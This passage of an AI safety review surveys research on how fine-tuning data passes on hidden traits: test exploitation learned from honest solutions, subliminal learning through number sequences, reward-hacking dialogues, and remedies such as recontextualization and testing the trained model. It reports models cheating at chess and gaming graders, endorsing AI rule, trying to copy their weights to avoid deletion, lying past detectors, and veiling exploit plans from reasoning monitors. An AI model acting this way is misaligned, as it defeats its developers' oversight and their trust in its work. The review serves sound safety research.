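A reply to the post proposed that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the model then keeps its answers consistent with the new reasoning. Suppose a model considers the tests in 10% of its attempts and exploits them in 40% of those, or 4% of all attempts. Training on data in which half the reasoning mentions tests and no solution exploits them might raise the share of attempts that consider the tests to 50%, but lower the rate of exploitation among those attempts only to 20%. The model would then exploit the tests in 10% of all attempts, up from 4%. If it had instead started by considering the tests in 90% of its attempts, its overall rate of exploitation would fall from 36% to 10%.

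This fits what happened when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Exploiting rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, removing the instruction led to more exploiting than leaving it in.

Some readers also questioned the data. One suggested that the filter had mostly removed problems that invite exploits, leaving text that mentions exploiting on problems where it is hard to do. Azarbal and colleagues answered that they had drawn ten samples per problem, so they could often keep an honest solution even to problems with high exploit rates. They predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Another objection was that the judge might have missed exploits. They responded by pointing to the manual check and to an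 earlier multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge and showed the same effect.

Several readers asked for a run that trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning caused the exploiting. Azarbal and colleagues agreed it would be valuable but had not done it. The experiment shows that training on correct answers can teach a model to exploit tests, but it used only 146 examples and one kind of task, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. Azarbal and colleagues think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their tests today.

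### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could find the suspicious passages in the perfect-labels experiment, but would find none in the training data for subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a copy of the teacher's base model on the rest. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

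Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and $\Delta_T$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

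$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards it whenever that change affects the training outputs at all. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If $\Delta_T$ was a gradient step on a loss that rewards the trait, the student's step also lowers that loss, to a first approximation.

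A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the model's preference for owls is $a$, its output on number tasks is $a+b$, and both weights start at 0. Raising $a$ to 1 in the teacher also raises its number output to 1. A student that matches this output with one gradient step of size 0.5 ends with $a=b=0.5$, which is half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had a different base model, its number output might be $b-a$. The same step would then give $a=-0.5$ and reduce its preference for owls.

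The argument covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

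The gradient for matching the teacher pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of the steps, although the average cosine similarity was below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small network. Removing the component has limited use as a remedy, since computing it requires knowing which trait to look for.

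### How far subliminal learning reaches

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Later work has found some transfer in that case, but much less than when the base model is shared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students gave that animal a higher probability than any control model did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pre-training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models occurred only after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability.

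*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why traits transfer poorly between different models. The teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept by different vectors, so the signal has little meaning in another model. The explanation also predicts which traits transfer. For four animals, adding the vector directly did not change the model's preference, and students did not learn those preferences from the teacher's numbers either.

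The effect also depends on the training method and the amount of data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by tuning the learning rate separately for each adapter size and by adding data. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Data that looks harmless in a small trial can therefore have a strong effect when more of it is used.

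Traits more serious than a favourite animal can transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those sequences cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of non-cheating teachers. In another experiment, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Training a different base model on such answers had no effect. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and they chose some settings because those settings strengthened the transfer.

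Letting the student write its own text doesn't prevent transfer. Askin and colleagues found that on-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher passed on more of the misalignment than ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's harmless-looking answers. Even a judge that gives one score per output can transmit a preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write lists of invented words or numbers and rewarded them using scores from a judge with a favourite animal. They detected transfer in 17 of 46 valid set-ups at their main statistical threshold. However, a typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by only about 7% and often didn't change the student's answers.

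### Harmless exploits and wider misbehaviour

A safety filter can also work as intended and still leave in the feature that causes harm. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each, a user asks for something like a poem, an email or a simple function and says how they will grade it, for instance by counting polite phrases or running a few unit tests. The assistant's answer scores well by that measure but is otherwise poor. A language model removed any dialogue with harmful or dishonest content.

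Training on these dialogues changed GPT-4.1's behavior well beyond tricks such as padding an email with polite phrases. The model tried to cheat in 94% of games in a chess environment, preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work, said that AI should rule over humans, and in some tests tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice.

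The breadth of the data seems to have mattered. Training GPT-4.1 on only the coding tasks made it exploit tests but did not cause the wider misbehaviour, which required varied tasks such as poetry. Mixing in many ordinary dialogues did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The coding result is mildly reassuring for developers who select only programs that pass tests, but Taylor and colleagues used simpler tasks than those in which models exploit tests in real training. Askin and colleagues cite research on realistic training environments in which filtering out episodes with exploits did not remove the later misalignment. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

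### Checking the reasoning

The obvious remedy for the perfect-labels case is to reject outputs whose reasoning includes a plan for an exploit, even if the final program is honest. If Azarbal and colleagues' prediction is right, this would reduce the effect but not eliminate it, though nobody has yet published a test. The filter would have to target intent to exploit rather than mistakes, because wrong reasoning can still improve a student's accuracy. Deleting all the reasoning would be safer, but the student would lose the worked steps.

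Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can also make the remaining exploit plans harder to detect. Suppose 10% of outputs openly plan an exploit and 1% do so in veiled terms, and the monitor catches 90% of the open plans and 20% of the veiled ones. Filtering reduces the share of outputs that plan an exploit from 11% to 2%, but veiled plans make up 44% of those that remain, up from 9%. Over repeated rounds, selection would favour veiled plans for the same reason that it favours exploits. The monitor would also become less useful for measuring the problem, because it would miss most of the remaining plans.

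*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* describes a reinforcement learning experiment with a reward model built from a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Lying at random would score −0.1 on average, which is worse than telling the truth, but a model that learns which lies the detector misses can score higher than an honest one.

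Reading single examples cannot reveal a trait hidden in number sequences, but analyzing the whole data set sometimes can. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a prompt that explains the training data. On preference data chosen to carry a hidden trait, it recovered prompts that described the trait, including one about causing suffering. This kind of screening is promising for data whose source is unknown, but it may miss traits that no short prompt can express, such as the letter-counting skill that Dubiński and colleagues transferred.

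### Changing how the data is generated

Recontextualization can also work in the opposite direction. A developer can generate outputs with an instruction that discourages exploits, then train on them with a prompt that permits or encourages exploits. The student thus practises avoiding exploits even when the prompt allows them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* tested this on tasks from School of Reward Hacks. Ordinary best-of-50 training on the flawed measure taught GPT-4.1-mini to exploit it, while recontextualized training made the model exploit it less than it had before training. A general warning against overfitting to the measure worked better than one that named the specific exploit, so a developer may not need to predict the exact fault.

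The method also reduced lying in the lie-detector experiment, and the later paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, adds results on flattery and on programs that overwrite their own tests. When the verifier was already good, as with a stronger lie detector, recontextualization gave lower rewards than ordinary training. It may also make a model less likely to follow instructions. It still has the best experimental support of the remedies that change the data, because the tests measured the behaviour of the trained models.

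For subliminal traits, taking data from a teacher with a different base model should instead remove most of the effect, though Tang and colleagues show that some can remain. This change does not stop students from learning habits that are visible in the text, which is why GPT-4o learned from GPT-4o-mini's reasoning. Rewriting the data is less dependable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws at the same frequencies, students in one family of small models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Askin and colleagues cite other cases of transfer through paraphrased text.

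The safest choice is a teacher without the unwanted trait. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could even restore a misaligned student's alignment. A developer must still show that the teacher is aligned, which requires testing the model itself rather than its outputs on the training prompts.

### Testing the trained model

Testing the trained model has an advantage over any screening of the data because it also captures the effects of the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues got almost no transfer or very strong transfer from the same number sequences, depending on the adapter's size. Inspecting the sequences alone could not have predicted both results. School of Reward Hacks also filtered harmful content out of its data, and only the tests on GPT-4.1 revealed the wider misbehaviour.

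Whether a test detects what a student has picked up can depend on the prompts it uses. Nief and colleagues trained a student that named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Feng, Springer and colleagues found students that didn't name their favourite animal when asked directly but mentioned it in answers to everyday questions. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a rule to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The students answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others, so a test without women's names would have missed the rule.

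Some methods examine the model's internals instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a hidden trait from the changes that LoRA made to the student, without access to the training data. This could help when a developer doesn't know what to ask the model. However, the method compares the changes with directions for particular words, so it works best for simple preferences.

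A control model makes any of these tests more informative. Dubiński and colleagues trained a second student on outputs from an unmodified teacher to separate the effect of the teacher's trait from that of training on numbers. *Steering RL Training* sets a similar standard for remedies in reinforcement learning: a model given the remedy should exploit its tests no more often than one trained without the loophole, and should solve at least as many problems. For selected data, the equivalent control is a student trained on accepted answers to the same prompts from a generator with no incentive to exploit the verifier.
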